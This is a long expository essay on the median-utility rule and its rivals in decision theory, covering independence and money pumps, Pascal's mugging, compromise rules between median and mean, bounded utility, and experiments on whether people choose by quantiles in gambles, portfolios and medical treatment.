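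The post compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from his other postulates before finding consistent geometries without it. It points out that Hammond's argument shows only that independence is sufficient for avoiding money pumps, not that it is necessary. An agent can also avoid them by keeping dynamic consistency and giving up consequentialism. A commenter accepted the logic but found it odd that an agent would insist on avoiding money pumps yet tolerate the results of giving up consequentialism. Such an agent sometimes takes an option that is worse, by its own standards, than another still open to it, and the objection to money pumps is also that the agent ends up with less than it could have had.

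Thornley raised a related dilemma about a resolute agent that reaches a point where it would like to abandon its plan. If it keeps to the plan, it either acts against its preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed them to suit the plan, which does not defend its original preferences. The author replied that the agent's preference was always about the whole course of events, so the agent prefers the planned action at every stage and its preference never changes.

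A median maximiser can say the same. It cares about the median of its entire policy, not the median of A alone. This is coherent, but it leaves the rule with very little practical use. Knowing that a median maximiser prefers A to B no longer lets us predict which it will choose when offered a choice between them, unless we also know every risk it has already survived.

The post's main example is Ole Peters's agent, which maximises the growth rate of its wealth. Commenters questioned whether this agent violates independence, since it behaves like someone who maximises expected log wealth. The author answered that the two behave differently when gains add rather than compound. The median maximiser is a clearer test, because the game with the draw shows exactly where the agent would abandon its plan if it reconsidered its options.

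Gustafsson defends independence with weaker assumptions and distinguishes several versions of the axiom. The weakest forbids only reversals: if the agent prefers A to B, it must not prefer B to A when each is mixed with the same chance of C. He needs two principles to show that rationality requires this. The first is that an agent must never follow a plan if it prefers the prospect of another available plan. The second is that rational preferences must never force an agent to break a requirement of rationality, in any possible situation. In the game with the draw, a median maximiser breaks the first principle whatever it does. If it would take A, it prefers the plan for B beforehand, and if it would take B, it prefers A when it reaches the choice.

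Expected utility theory needs a stronger version of independence, which requires that the agent still prefer A after the mixing rather than become indifferent. To argue for it, Gustafsson also assumes completeness, transitivity, that a strict preference survives a slight worsening of the preferred option, and that improving one possible outcome while worsening none always makes a prospect better. The median rule violates the last assumption even without a decision tree, since improving outcomes away from the median often leaves the median unchanged.

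Someone can therefore accept the argument against the median rule and still reject expected utility. To show this, Gustafsson invents a theory that he doesn't think anybody should believe. It scores a prospect by the probability of a good outcome minus the probability of a "cancelling" one, and counts any negative result as zero. Under this theory, mixing never reverses a preference, but it can remove one, because a large enough chance of the cancelling outcome reduces both options' scores to zero.

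An agent might resist by denying that merely possible situations matter. Armstrong leans this way on population ethics. He suggests that a median maximiser can prefer a small, very happy population to a huge one whose members are barely happy, and that if it makes no other choice of this kind, it will meet "hypothetical paradoxes, just not actual ones". That works for an agent that knows which choices it will face. But games with a draw and then a choice are ordinary, such as applying for a job and having to choose between two offices if you get it.

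Benja Fallenstein, whose 2012 defence of expected utility the post also discusses, gives a more intuitive reason for independence. If one experimental result would make a plan more attractive and the other would make it no less so, the plan should already be more attractive than it seems. Before the draw, the median maximiser ranks the plan for A below the plan for B, even though one result would put A ahead and the other would leave the two tied.

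In a comment that the post quotes, Scott Garrabrant disputes an assumption behind this way of thinking, which he says is made by every argument for utility that he knows of. The assumption is that an agent who observes something stops caring about the possible worlds in which it would have observed something else. Updateless agents continue to care about those worlds. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai wrote that UDT came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom. In 2009 he had pointed out that the axiom fails for *indexical* uncertainty (uncertainty about one's own place in the world), and Vladimir Nesov had extended the point to other kinds of uncertainty. Dai wrote up UDT two months later. That version still maximised expected utility when the agent was uncertain about mathematics. Dai had labelled this a temporary placeholder, and he says the problem is still open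 as far as he knows.

This work offers precedent for a median maximiser that refuses to reconsider its policy after the draw. But it gives no reason to choose the policy by its median, since an updateless agent could equally well compare averages or worst cases. The Allais paradox, the best-known evidence that people violate independence, gives no reason either. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. A median maximiser has neither preference, because both options in the first pair have a median of $1 million and both in the second have a median of $0.

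### What the agent has to give up

Hammond's argument, as the post states it, omits the assumption that an agent judges plans by the overall probabilities of their final outcomes. The recursive agent shows that the argument needs this assumption. It carries out its plans and considers only what can still happen, but because it doesn't judge plans by those overall probabilities, it can still violate independence, and does so whenever a single draw settles everything. A median maximiser would like to do three things: judge plans by those overall probabilities, choose at each point by looking only forwards, and carry out the plan it ranks highest. It can always do two of them. In the game with the draw it can't do all three, because the overall probabilities favour the plan for B, but looking forwards on arrival favours A.

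| Procedure | What the agent gives up | What this costs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one policy in advance | Looking only forwards | Dangers that it has already escaped govern its choices, and it must fix a starting point before it has any evidence |
| Foresee later choices | Carrying out the plan it ranks highest | It pays to remove its own options and to avoid free information |
| Take medians stage by stage | Judging plans by overall probabilities | It can value a 0.25% chance at the full prize, and will pay to change when it hears the results |

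The conflict arises only in some decisions. Mixing moves the agent's comparison to a different quantile, so it can reverse a preference for A over B only if B has the higher quantile at some level other than the median. If A's quantile is at least as high as B's at every level, a median maximiser never has to prefer B, at any stage or under any of the three procedures. But then A is at least as likely as B to exceed any given payoff, so an expected-utility maximiser who likes larger payoffs would never prefer B either.

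## Rules between the median and the mean

Armstrong and Houshalter, the two main defenders of the median rule, each also proposed a rule that falls between the median and the mean, hoping to refuse the mugger without ignoring a 49% chance of death. Statisticians and philosophers have developed others. Each rule ignores something, and most have a setting that determines how much.

### Averaging several quantiles

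In *Mean of quantiles*, published the day after his post on the median, Armstrong (2015) suggested averaging the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. For the five-outcome lottery, these are 10, 20 and 50, so its value under this rule is 26.7, between the median of 20 and the mean of 41. More generally, the agent can divide the distribution into *n* equally probable parts and average the *n* − 1 cut points. The lottery's value is 39.4 with *n* = 100 and 40.8 with *n* = 1,000.

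Armstrong suspected that the value always approaches the mean, where one exists. A commenter called gjm showed why. Let G(*t*) be the *t*-quantile. The rule computes

[G(1/*n*) + G(2/*n*) + … + G((*n* − 1)/*n*)] / (*n* − 1),

which approximates the area under the graph of G between 0 and 1. That area is the mean, because a narrow strip of the graph has a width equal to some probability and a height equal to the outcome at that rank. Very large outcomes at the ends don't upset the argument. Since G never decreases, the sum of the cut points divided by *n* lies between the area up to 1 − 1/*n* and the area from 1/*n* onwards, and both approach the full area.

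If nothing else is at stake, the rule ignores an extreme outcome whose probability is below 1/*n*, because no cut point falls on it. An agent who averages the quartiles will refuse a button with a 49% chance of death, if death is bad enough, but will press one with a 24% chance. Armstrong pointed out that the agent pays Pascal's mugger if *n* is large enough. If the mugger has a one-in-a-trillion chance of keeping his word, the agent pays once *n* is above a trillion, provided the mugger promises enough.

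The rule also gives up the median's main theoretical attraction, which is that it requires only a ranking of outcomes. Averaging the quartiles requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. So does every other compromise that respects dominance, because by Chambers's theorem single quantiles are the only such rules that need just a ranking.

### The median of an average

In the comments under *Median utility rather than mean?*, Houshalter proposed drawing *n* outcomes from the distribution, averaging them, repeating this endlessly, and taking the median of all the averages. With *n* = 1 this is the ordinary median, and as *n* grows it approaches the mean. With *n* = 2, the value of the five-outcome lottery rises from 20 to 30.

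Lumifer objected that anyone who can sample from a distribution already knows it, so sampling only adds noise. But endless repetition removes the noise, and the result is an exact property of the distribution, namely the amount a median maximiser would pay per copy for *n* independent copies of the gamble. Houshalter's rule is therefore a precise form of Armstrong's suggestion that the agent add imagined decisions to its real ones.

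Houshalter thought that with *n* = 100 the rule would "roughly" ignore anything with less than a 1% chance. If a gamble has one rare outcome, with probability *p*, and is otherwise certain, that outcome affects the median average only when it is more likely than not to occur at least once in *n* draws, which means 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ > 1/2. For *n* = 100, the cut-off is about 0.7%.

Unlike Armstrong's rule, this one has the odd feature that raising a gamble's most likely prize can leave the gamble's value unchanged. Suppose a gamble pays 0 with probability 30%, some middle prize with probability 45%, and 10 with probability 25%. With *n* = 2, the rule values the gamble at the middle prize if that prize is 5 or less, and at 5 otherwise, so raising the middle prize from 5 to 9 makes no difference. Houshalter soon judged Armstrong's idea "much better".

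### Trimming the ends

Another commenter, twanvl, pointed out that statisticians already had a well-known compromise, the *trimmed mean*, which discards the lowest *x*% and the highest *x*% of the distribution and averages the rest. Discarding nothing gives the mean, and discarding almost half from each end gives the median. Trimming 10% from each end of the five-outcome lottery removes exactly the 0 and the 200, and the remaining outcomes average 26.25.

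Trimming removes a fixed share of probability, however the outcomes are distributed. If the worst outcome is a disaster with a 9% chance, 10% trimming removes it. If the disaster has an 11% chance, trimming removes ten of the eleven percentage points, so it counts for only slightly more than a 1% chance would without trimming.

The mean, the median, the mean of quantiles and the trimmed mean are all what economists call *rank-dependent* rules. To apply one, we line up the possible worlds from worst to best, give each position a weight, and average. The mean spreads the weight evenly along the line, while the median puts it all at the midpoint. The mean of quantiles puts equal weights at *n* − 1 evenly spaced points, and 10% trimming spreads the weight evenly over the middle 80%. Houshalter's median of averages isn't rank-dependent, because its weights can depend on the distances between outcomes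 as well as on their ranks.

### A philosophical case for weighting by rank

Lara Buchak, a philosopher, has defended one version of this approach, *risk-weighted expected utility*, as rational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the agent has a *risk function* r as well as utilities and probabilities. List the possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and let p₂ be the chance of getting at least u₂, p₃ the chance of getting at least u₃, and so on. The gamble's value is

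u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

The agent starts with the guaranteed minimum and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(*p*), where *p* is the chance of getting at least that much. If r(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If r is 0 up to one half and 1 above it, improvements up to the median count in full and the rest don't count, so the formula gives the median.

Buchak is mainly interested in people who give extra weight to the worse possibilities. With r(*p*) = *p*², for example, a gamble is worth the average of the worse of two independent draws from it, so the five-outcome lottery is worth 17.5.

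The encyclopedia motivates Buchak's theory with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting at least one. Expected utility theory has to describe both as getting less from a second cup than from the first, which is false of the second drinker. Buchak's theory can represent the first drinker's reason in the utility function and the second drinker's in the risk function.

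The theory also allows the common choices in the Allais paradox, which neither expected utility nor the median rule can produce. Suppose $5 million is twice as good as $1 million and r(*p*) = *p*². A certain $1 million is worth 1, and the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so the agent takes the certain money. In the other pair, a 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and an 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121, so the agent takes the chance at $5 million.

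This defence does little to support the median rule. It may be reasonable to care more about what happens if things go badly, but the median ignores how badly they go. Buchak's kind of caution also doesn't stop the mugger. With r(*p*) = *p*², a one-in-a-trillion chance of a reward counts as one in 10²⁴, and a large enough promised reward can still make up for that. A threat works even better, because a tiny chance of the worst outcome counts for about twice its probability.

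In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that when we make a moral decision, we should consider the larger series of decisions it belongs to. All but the most risk-averse agents would want to maximise expected value across the whole series. For example, the agent with r(*p*) = *p*² values one of Samuelson's bets, an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, at −$25, but a hundred of them at about $4,150. If the series should guide the single choice, as Zhao holds, the agent has a reason to accept each bet. Like Armstrong's argument for the median, Zhao's argument requires the risks to be sufficiently independent.

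### Ignoring small probabilities

A more direct way to refuse long shots is to treat any sufficiently small probability as zero and maximise expected utility over the remaining outcomes. The idea goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the St Petersburg game. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) defends it by arguing that maximising expected utility can needlessly give someone a high probability of ending up "poor and on death's door".

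A dialogue in Kosonen's (2022) thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, takes this to an extreme. Satan offers humanity a coin toss. Heads brings bliss on a vast number of planets, and tails brings fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth, after which he returns with the same offer. Even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers, the chance of even one head is less than one in a googolplex. Pascal, who maximises expected utility with an unbounded utility function, accepts every time. Repeating the gamble doesn't make a win likely, because the game ends long before he can expect one.

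Sotala, in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, uses repetition to decide where the threshold should be. Suppose somebody could accept one mugging every second for sixty years, each with a 10⁻²¹ chance of paying off. After about 1.9 billion deals, the chance that none had paid off would still be 0.999999999998. Sotala therefore proposes ignoring a probability when

(number of such chances in a lifetime) × (probability) < 1.

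The threshold then depends on how long the agent expects to live. Sotala finds this partly sensible, since someone in constant danger has little reason to invest in long shots, while someone in a safe country may reasonably consider being frozen in the hope of later revival. But Sotala admits that a limit of 1 is probably too high because it would mean not wearing seat belts. A lower limit could reflect the agent's attitude to risk, though Sotala doesn't know how to choose it.

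Commenters found a more basic problem. Suppose an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Each risk falls below the threshold, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disease is 63%. The agent's diet therefore depends on whether it treats disease as one risk or as a million separate ones. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this kind of problem *partition sensitivity*.

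It also arises for ordinary precautions. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million chance of injury. At one crossing a day for eighty years, the total risk is about one in five. Hardly anyone would call looking both ways a response to a Pascalian mugging. The post also notes that pilots train for engine failures, although these cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. It concludes that a risk deserves ordinary treatment if some reasonable way of dividing it up puts it at one in a million or more.

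One of Sotala's commenters described an "Inverse Lottery" that would exploit people who use such a threshold. Ten thousand people take a ticket. One of them has to pay $20,000 and the rest receive $1 each, so the organiser makes $10,001. Somebody who will play only once ignores the 0.01% chance of losing and takes a ticket.

Kosonen distinguishes several ways to ignore small probabilities. The naive version ignores each outcome that is sufficiently improbable. This fails badly in a lottery with a trillion tickets and a trillion different prizes, because it ignores every outcome. *Tail discounting* instead ranks all the outcomes and ignores the extreme ends of the ranking. It is closely related to the trimmed mean, and it doesn't depend on how the agent names or groups the outcomes. It does depend on how the agent groups its decisions. A trimmed mean ignores the danger of a single road crossing,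 but may count it when applied to a lifetime of crossings.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

The other main rival keeps expected utility but puts a ceiling on utility, so that a small enough probability of any reward, however large the mugger says it is, can't be worth $5. This satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so unlike most of the rules above, it isn't open to the money pump. Kosonen adds that standard axiomatisations of expected utility require utility to be bounded.

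A bounded utility function also doesn't require an agent to think that additional lives matter less. AlexMennen described someone who thinks an outcome's goodness is proportional to the number of happy people in it, but who evaluates gambles by averaging a bounded function of that number, such as its arctangent. This person's choices satisfy the axioms even though they aren't averaging goodness, and their utility function in the theorem's sense is the arctangent.

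In *Against Expected Utility*, Houshalter argued against a ceiling on utility by describing an agent with a ceiling near 1,000 lives that refuses a 99% chance of saving 2,000. He thought no ceiling could solve the problem, because a utility function depends on the size of a reward, not its probability.

AlexMennen replied that the ceiling was far too low, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose the utility of saving *N* lives is 1 − e^(−*N*/*c*). The ceiling is then worth as much as *c* lives would be if each counted in full. In Houshalter's example, saving 2,000 lives is only 0.001% better than saving 1,000, which requires *c* to be about 87, but the agent accepts the bet if *c* is above 218.

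The ceiling can't be too high either. If $5,000 saves a life, then $5 is worth a thousandth of a life. An agent with a ceiling worth more than a billion lives will therefore pay $5 to a mugger who has a one-in-a-trillion chance of delivering everything he promises. That leaves a wide range between 218 and a billion, but a more credible mugger would narrow it.

AlexMennen also argued that refusing Houshalter's kind of bet is right when the numbers are large enough. AlexMennen expected most people to refuse to exchange a flourishing civilisation of 3↑↑↑3 happy people for a 99% chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 happy people and a 1% chance of extinction. Houshalter said he would currently accept, though he wasn't certain.

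AlexMennen thinks our preferences were bounded all along. This can be tested with two outcomes, one slightly better than the other, and a very small probability *p*. The test is whether there are a prize so wonderful and a disaster so terrible that the agent would accept the slightly worse outcome to have a chance *p* of the prize instead of the same chance of the disaster. If no such pair exists for some *p*, the agent's utility is bounded. However, this test assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. A median maximiser with nothing else at stake would also appear to have bounded utility, and Houshalter would say that this reflects its decision rule rather than its values.

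Bounded utility also has a drawback in ethics. Kosonen shows that if the value of an outcome is the sum of people's wellbeing, an agent who follows a bounded rule will sometimes choose a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some. With *c* = 87, for example, the rescuer in Carlsmith's case of the thousand drowning people makes the safe choice, even though all thousand would reject it.

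### Two gambles under every rule

The table compares the rules on two made-up gambles, with nothing else at stake and utility measured in dollars. In one, a mugger asks for $5 and has a one-in-a-trillion chance of delivering $10³⁰. In the other, the agent has a 5% chance of losing $100,000 and can pay to remove that risk. The bounded agent uses a smooth utility curve that levels off at $1 million in both directions, a simplified version of one suggested by a commenter on Sotala's post.

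| Rule | Pays the mugger? | Most it would pay to remove the 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | $5,000 |
| Median | No | $0 |
| Mean of the quartiles | No | $0 |
| Mean of quantiles, *n* = 100 | No | $5,051 |
| Mean of quantiles, *n* = 2 trillion | Yes | $5,000 |
| Median of averages, *n* = 10 | No | $0 |
| Median of averages, *n* = 100 | No | $5,000 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | No | $0 |
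| Trimmed mean, 1% from each end | No | $4,082 |
| Risk-weighted, r(*p*) = *p*² | Yes | $9,750 |
| Fixed threshold of one in a million | No | $5,000 |
| Sotala's threshold | No, unless it expects a trillion such offers | $5,000 if it will face at least 20 such risks, otherwise $0 |
| Bounded utility | No | $4,983 |

An agent can refuse the mugger and still take the 5% risk seriously by following any rule with a cut-off between one in a trillion and 5%. The examples therefore give no reason to prefer one of these rules to another, or to set the cut-off at 1% rather than one in a million.

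### What would make one compromise better

Lumifer asked Armstrong and Houshalter, "in taking your compromise, what are you optimizing for?" If the mean and the median differ, the distribution is lopsided, and Lumifer said nobody can call one summary of it better than another without first deciding how to treat the lopsidedness.

gjm compared Armstrong's average of the quartiles with John Tukey's *trimean*, which counts the median twice, and guessed that the trimean was better for most purposes. The trimean tolerates more contamination in the data than the mean, and it is less noisy than the median when the data are well behaved. For large samples of normal data, the median has an efficiency of about 0.64, where 1 is the best possible. But gjm doubted that this was relevant. Statistical criteria like these are for estimating an unknown quantity from a sample, whereas Armstrong's agent already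 has the whole distribution and wants to know how to choose.

Houshalter answered that the choice is partly subjective, and that we should judge a rule by how closely it matches the behaviour we actually want. In *Against Expected Utility* he proposed describing each agent with two functions, one that scores outcomes and one that scores probability distributions over those scores. Lumifer asked what behaviour we actually want. AlexMennen objected that utilities are a way of modelling our preferences, so it makes little sense to have a further preference about whether to average them or take their median.

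Like the earlier objection from the definition of utility, this objection works only against someone who defines utility by choices between gambles. But Houshalter's answer is still weak, because it makes the rule a summary of judgements we have already made. Someone who sets *n* = 100 because it gives the right answers about seat belts and muggers can't then cite the rule as a reason for those answers.

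Armstrong wanted the value of two gambles held together to equal the sum of their separate values. He wanted this to hold even for distributions that have no mean, when they are valued by the mean of quantiles with *n* growing without limit. gjm correctly suspected that it doesn't hold in that case. Let X have the Cauchy distribution centred on 0. Let Y equal X whenever X is positive, and otherwise be an independent draw from the negative half of the same distribution. The method gives X and Y a value of 0 each but gives their sum a value of about −0.44.

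For ordinary gambles, additivity excludes every compromise between the median and the mean. Suppose exactly one of a hundred tickets will win $100, and each has the same chance. A rule that depends only on distributions must value the tickets equally. Together they are worth a certain $100, so if values add up, each must be worth $1, its average payout. A trimmed mean that drops 5% from each end gives every ticket a value of zero, and an agent who applied it to each sale separately would sell all hundred for a penny each.

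Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why some discomfort is unavoidable. In their example, an agent starts with a guaranteed $1 and is offered a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the prize by a thousand and lowers the chance of winning it by 1% of its current value. Every trade looks like an improvement, but after 2,750 of them the chance is below one in a trillion. An agent who accepts every trade and has transitive preferences must prefer that long shot to the guaranteed dollar, and would do so even if the starting prize were much larger. Beckstead and Thomas call this *recklessness*. An agent who refuses a trade gives up an enormous increase in the prize to avoid a slight increase in risk, which they call *timidity*. The only other option is to give up transitivity.

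An agent using the mean, or the risk-weighted rule with r(*p*) = *p*², accepts every step if its utility is proportional to money. The median maximiser refuses the 69th step, which would take the chance of winning just below one half. An agent using 1% trimming refuses the 459th, and one with a threshold of one in a million refuses the 1,375th. The agent with the $1 million ceiling refuses the fourth step, when the chance of winning would fall from 97% to 96%. Raising its ceiling to 10³⁰ only postpones the refusal to the twelfth step, where the chance is still about 89%. AlexMennen's higher ceiling moves the refusal to larger stakes, but Houshalter was right that the size of the prize triggers it, not the improbability of winning.

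## Whether people choose by medians, and where the rule is used

Houshalter suggested in *Against Expected Utility* that a rule between the median and the mean describes human choices better than expected utility does. Experimenters have compared people's choices with the predictions of the median and other single quantiles. Their results give his suggestion some support, although the experiments didn't test his compromise rules.

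### Bids for the St Petersburg game

In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, Hayden and Platt (2009) asked people what they would pay for a version of the game that starts at $1. Half of all games pay $1 and a quarter pay $2, so every amount from $1 to $2 is a median. Hayden and Platt use the midpoint, $1.50.

Twenty students bid with real money. They had received $5 or $10 a week earlier, so that it would feel like their own. The experimenters drew a price at random, and any student who had bid more than that price paid it and played. The students' median bid was $1.75. Another 220 people, most of them newspaper readers who had volunteered for online surveys, made hypothetical bids, with a median of $1.50. Other theories predict much higher bids. For example, Colin Camerer calculated that someone who minds losses twice as much as they enjoy gains, and who knows the bank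 can't pay more than $1 billion, would pay up to $17.55 for a game that starts at $2.

Bids varied widely around the median. Only seven of the 220 bid exactly $1.50. About 56% bid between $1 and $2 inclusive, 18% bid less, and a quarter bid more, including one who offered $50,000.

The variations on the game provide better evidence. When the experimenters changed the smallest prize, bids changed in proportion. Capping the largest prize made little difference. A cap of $8 gives the game an average payoff of $2.50 and a cap of $32,768 gives it an average of $8.50, but the median bid was $1.50 or $2 in every capped version. People also bid more *per game* when they could play 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and the median payoff per game rises in the same way. (For 100 and 1,000 games they bid more than the median.)

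Hayden and Platt argue that if people bid little because extra money matters less to them as they get richer, they should bid less per game when offered more games. But people who already own the games can value each one more when they have more of them. Someone with logarithmic utility and no other money would accept $2 for one play but want about $2.41 each for two, because two plays are less likely to both go badly than one is. The higher bids therefore don't rule out every explanation based on utility.

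Some participants explained their bids, and the largest group of comments, 41%, fell into a category for the median or the chance of a given outcome. The published example of this category comes from someone who bid $8 because it gave them a 12.5% chance of at least breaking even. That person considered probabilities, but a median maximiser would never bid $8. Hayden and Platt suspect that people combine several strategies, and accept that other models might explain the bids.

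### Choices between small gambles

The most direct test comes from de Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2020), in *Do People Maximize Quantiles?* They recruited 61 undergraduates at the University of Arizona, who each made 242 choices between two gambles:

- A pays $6 with probability *p* and otherwise $10.
- B pays $2 with probability *q* and otherwise $16.

Both probabilities ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, giving 121 combinations. The students went through all of them twice, once with B's top prize at $16 and once at $24.

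The higher prize for B helps to separate the two theories. When *p* is 0.3, someone who maximises average earnings takes B if *q* is at most 0.5 with the $16 prize, or at most 0.6 with the $24 prize. A median maximiser takes B whenever *q* is below 0.5, with either prize. The students chose B more often when its prize was higher, which a pure quantile rule doesn't predict, but the increase was smaller than expected utility predicts if their attitude to risk stays the same.

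For each student, the experimenters estimated the quantile that best fitted their choices and the best-fitting utility function of the form *x*^γ, where *x* is the payoff. They counted how many of the student's choices each model predicted correctly. Depending on the cut-off used for a prediction, the quantile model did better for 19 to 25 of the 61 students, and expected utility for 35 to 40. The two models' average success rates differed by less than one percentage point.

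The average estimated quantile was 0.42, and about 80% of the estimates were between 0.3 and 0.6. When the experimenters treated the whole group as one person, the best-fitting quantile was 0.35. The typical student was therefore more cautious than a median maximiser. The average was 0.38 for women and 0.45 for men.

In the second part, the students chose a rule and a computer used it to make 121 choices for them. Three of the six rules maximised the average of earnings, of their square root, or of their square. The other three maximised the amount that the student had at least a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of earning. Average earnings and the 50% rule were the most popular. The students chose a rule eight times, for gambles with different payoffs, and the experimenters classified the students by how consistently they chose from one of these two families of rules. The last column of the table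 gives the number we would expect in *each* family if every student had tossed a coin to decide between the two.

| Choices needed from one family | Quantile | Expected utility | Neither | Expected in each family by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 8 | 19 | 29 | 13 | 22 |
| At least 6 of 8 | 13 | 17 | 31 | 9 |
| At least 7 of 8 | 10 | 12 | 39 | 2 |

The 19 quantile maximisers in the first row are not evidence of a stable preference, because choosing by coin toss would produce slightly more than 19. The ten in the last row are much better evidence, but most students switched between families too often to pass the test used in that row.

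De Castro and colleagues conclude that quantiles describe 30% to 50% of people better than expected utility does. The journal version (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2022) gives a range of 32% to 55%.

### Other explanations of the choices

These gambles make quantile maximisation hard to distinguish from simpler habits. B's top prize is better than anything A pays, and its low prize, $2, is worse. Someone who maximises the 0.4-quantile therefore takes B whenever the chance of getting $2 is below 40%, and never needs to look at A. A student who refuses B when its bad outcome seems too likely will make the same choices without thinking about quantiles.

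More general theories might also fit better. Expected utility and quantile maximisation are both rank-dependent, so a model that allows any utility function and any weights by rank can't fit worse than either. No single quantile can explain the common choices in the Allais paradox, because preferring the certain $1 million requires a quantile of 0.01 or lower, while preferring the 10% chance of $5 million requires one above 0.9. De Castro and colleagues suggest testing quantiles against prospect theory, which also weights probabilities, but note that it has more adjustable parameters. A different utility function might also have improved the results for expected utility.

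Another problem is that the experimenters paid each student for one randomly chosen decision, which is standard practice. People who satisfy the independence axiom should treat each decision as though it were the only one, but quantile maximisers violate that axiom. Suppose only the 121 choices with the $16 prize counted, and a student maximised the amount they had at least a 50% chance of earning from the whole set. They would take B whenever it had any chance of paying $16, because B's chance of paying $16 averages exactly 50% across those choices. They would do so even when B had a 90% chance of paying $2 and A was certain to pay $10. The experiment can identify quantile maximisers only if they consider each choice separately, which is the opposite of Armstrong's advice.

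The students' combined choices looked like something between the two models, as Houshalter could point out, but this could happen if some students followed one model and some the other, without anyone using a compromise. The probabilities were also all multiples of 10%, so the choices don't show how people treat a one-in-a-million risk.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the median is a good guide to choice, because people sometimes make choices they regret once somebody explains the consequences. Houshalter wanted a rule that matches the behaviour we want, but the experiments record only what people did.

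### Choosing a portfolio

Some businesses use quantiles deliberately. Banks measure risk by *value at risk*, which is based on a low quantile of returns, typically the 1st or 5th percentile. Oil companies describe a prospective well by the amounts it has a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of exceeding. An investor might choose the portfolio with the highest median return to avoid picking a bad investment because of a tiny chance of an enormous gain.

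Maximising the median has strange consequences for diversification, or spreading money over several assets. If returns are independent and symmetrical, a portfolio's median return is the weighted average of its assets' medians. A median maximiser therefore puts everything into the asset with the highest median, however small its advantage and however risky it is. If two assets have the same median, the investor doesn't care how the money is divided between them.

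Investors who maximise a lower quantile have a reason to diversify. In *Experiments on portfolio selection*, De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022) consider one asset that pays anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood and an independent one that pays anything from 0 to 2 with equal likelihood. The second stochastically dominates the first, but someone who maximises the 0.2-quantile splits their money equally between them. The split has a 0.2-quantile of 0.45, compared with 0.4 for the second asset alone, because the two assets are unlikely to do badly at the same time.

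When returns are lopsided, a median maximiser may diversify too, though often not by much. An example is a choice among many start-ups that each have an independent 30% chance of returning ten times the investment and otherwise return nothing.

| Start-ups, with equal stakes | Median return, as a multiple of the money invested | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70% |
| 2 | 5 | 49% |
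| 20 | 3 | 0.08% |

The average return is three times the investment in every row. A median maximiser chooses two start-ups, the smallest number that makes at least one success more likely than not, and accepts a 49% chance of losing everything. No other way of dividing the money gives a higher median.

The investor also never combines a risky asset with a safe one, except when indifferent between them. If a fraction *w* of the money is in the safe asset, which pays *r*, the median payoff is *w* × *r* plus (1 − *w*) times the risky asset's median. This is highest when all the money is in the asset with the higher median. The same is true for any other quantile. By contrast, an investor who weighs average return against variance will often hold some of each, and will gradually move money from one to the other as the safe return changes.

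De Castro and colleagues tested these predictions with 71 students, who divided 100 tokens between two assets in each of 90 tasks. They compared the quantile model with a *mean-variance* model, in which an investor maximises the average payoff minus a penalty proportional to the payoff's variance. The students' estimated quantiles averaged 0.32, and only a few were above 0.5.

Across all the tasks together, the mean-variance model fit most students' choices better than the quantile model did. But when the experimenters analysed the tasks separately, the quantile model fit better in many of them. The experimenters suggest that people concentrate their money in one asset when it is clearly better, and spread it out when the difference is hard to judge.

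The quantile model fails in some of the tasks with a safe asset. When the alternative was a random payoff between $0 and $20, most students put less than a quarter of their tokens into a safe $2, roughly as the model predicts. But as the safe payoff rose, they moved their tokens towards it gradually, whereas a median maximiser would have switched completely at $10 and a 0.32-quantile maximiser at $6.40.

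De Castro and colleagues note that quantile preferences could help explain why many real investors diversify so little. But the median rule is hard to recommend to anyone who can't afford to lose their savings. A lower quantile encourages more caution, but it still doesn't let investors move gradually between a safe asset and a risky one.

### Choosing a treatment

Medical outcomes can also be lopsided enough to make an average misleading. Suppose a group of cancer patients would each live for two years without a drug. With it, one in ten lives for 20 years and the rest live for one. Average survival rises to 2.9 years, but the median and the lower quartile both fall to one. In a clinical trial, researchers can also often estimate the median once half the patients have died, without waiting to learn how long the rest will live.

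A lower quantile may suit a policymaker better than the median. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, give as examples survival among the worst-off patients and earnings among the lowest-paid people in a job training programme. They also cite simulations by Wang and colleagues in which the treatment with the best average result harms patients at the lower end. When a policymaker chooses for a whole population, the outcomes below the median happen to actual people, so a rule that ignores how bad those outcomes are is difficult to defend.

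Choosing by quantiles also makes it harder to learn from data. Guggenberger and colleagues study a decision-maker who sees results from a limited sample of treated and untreated people, with every outcome scored between 0 and 1. *Regret* is the difference between the best quantile the decision-maker could have achieved and the one their method achieves, counting the luck of the sample as part of the uncertainty. Under the *minimax regret* criterion, the best method is the one whose largest possible regret is smallest. This criterion narrows down the choice of method for average outcomes, but they prove that for quantiles the largest possible regret is always 1, so every method does equally well by this criterion, including one that ignores the data.

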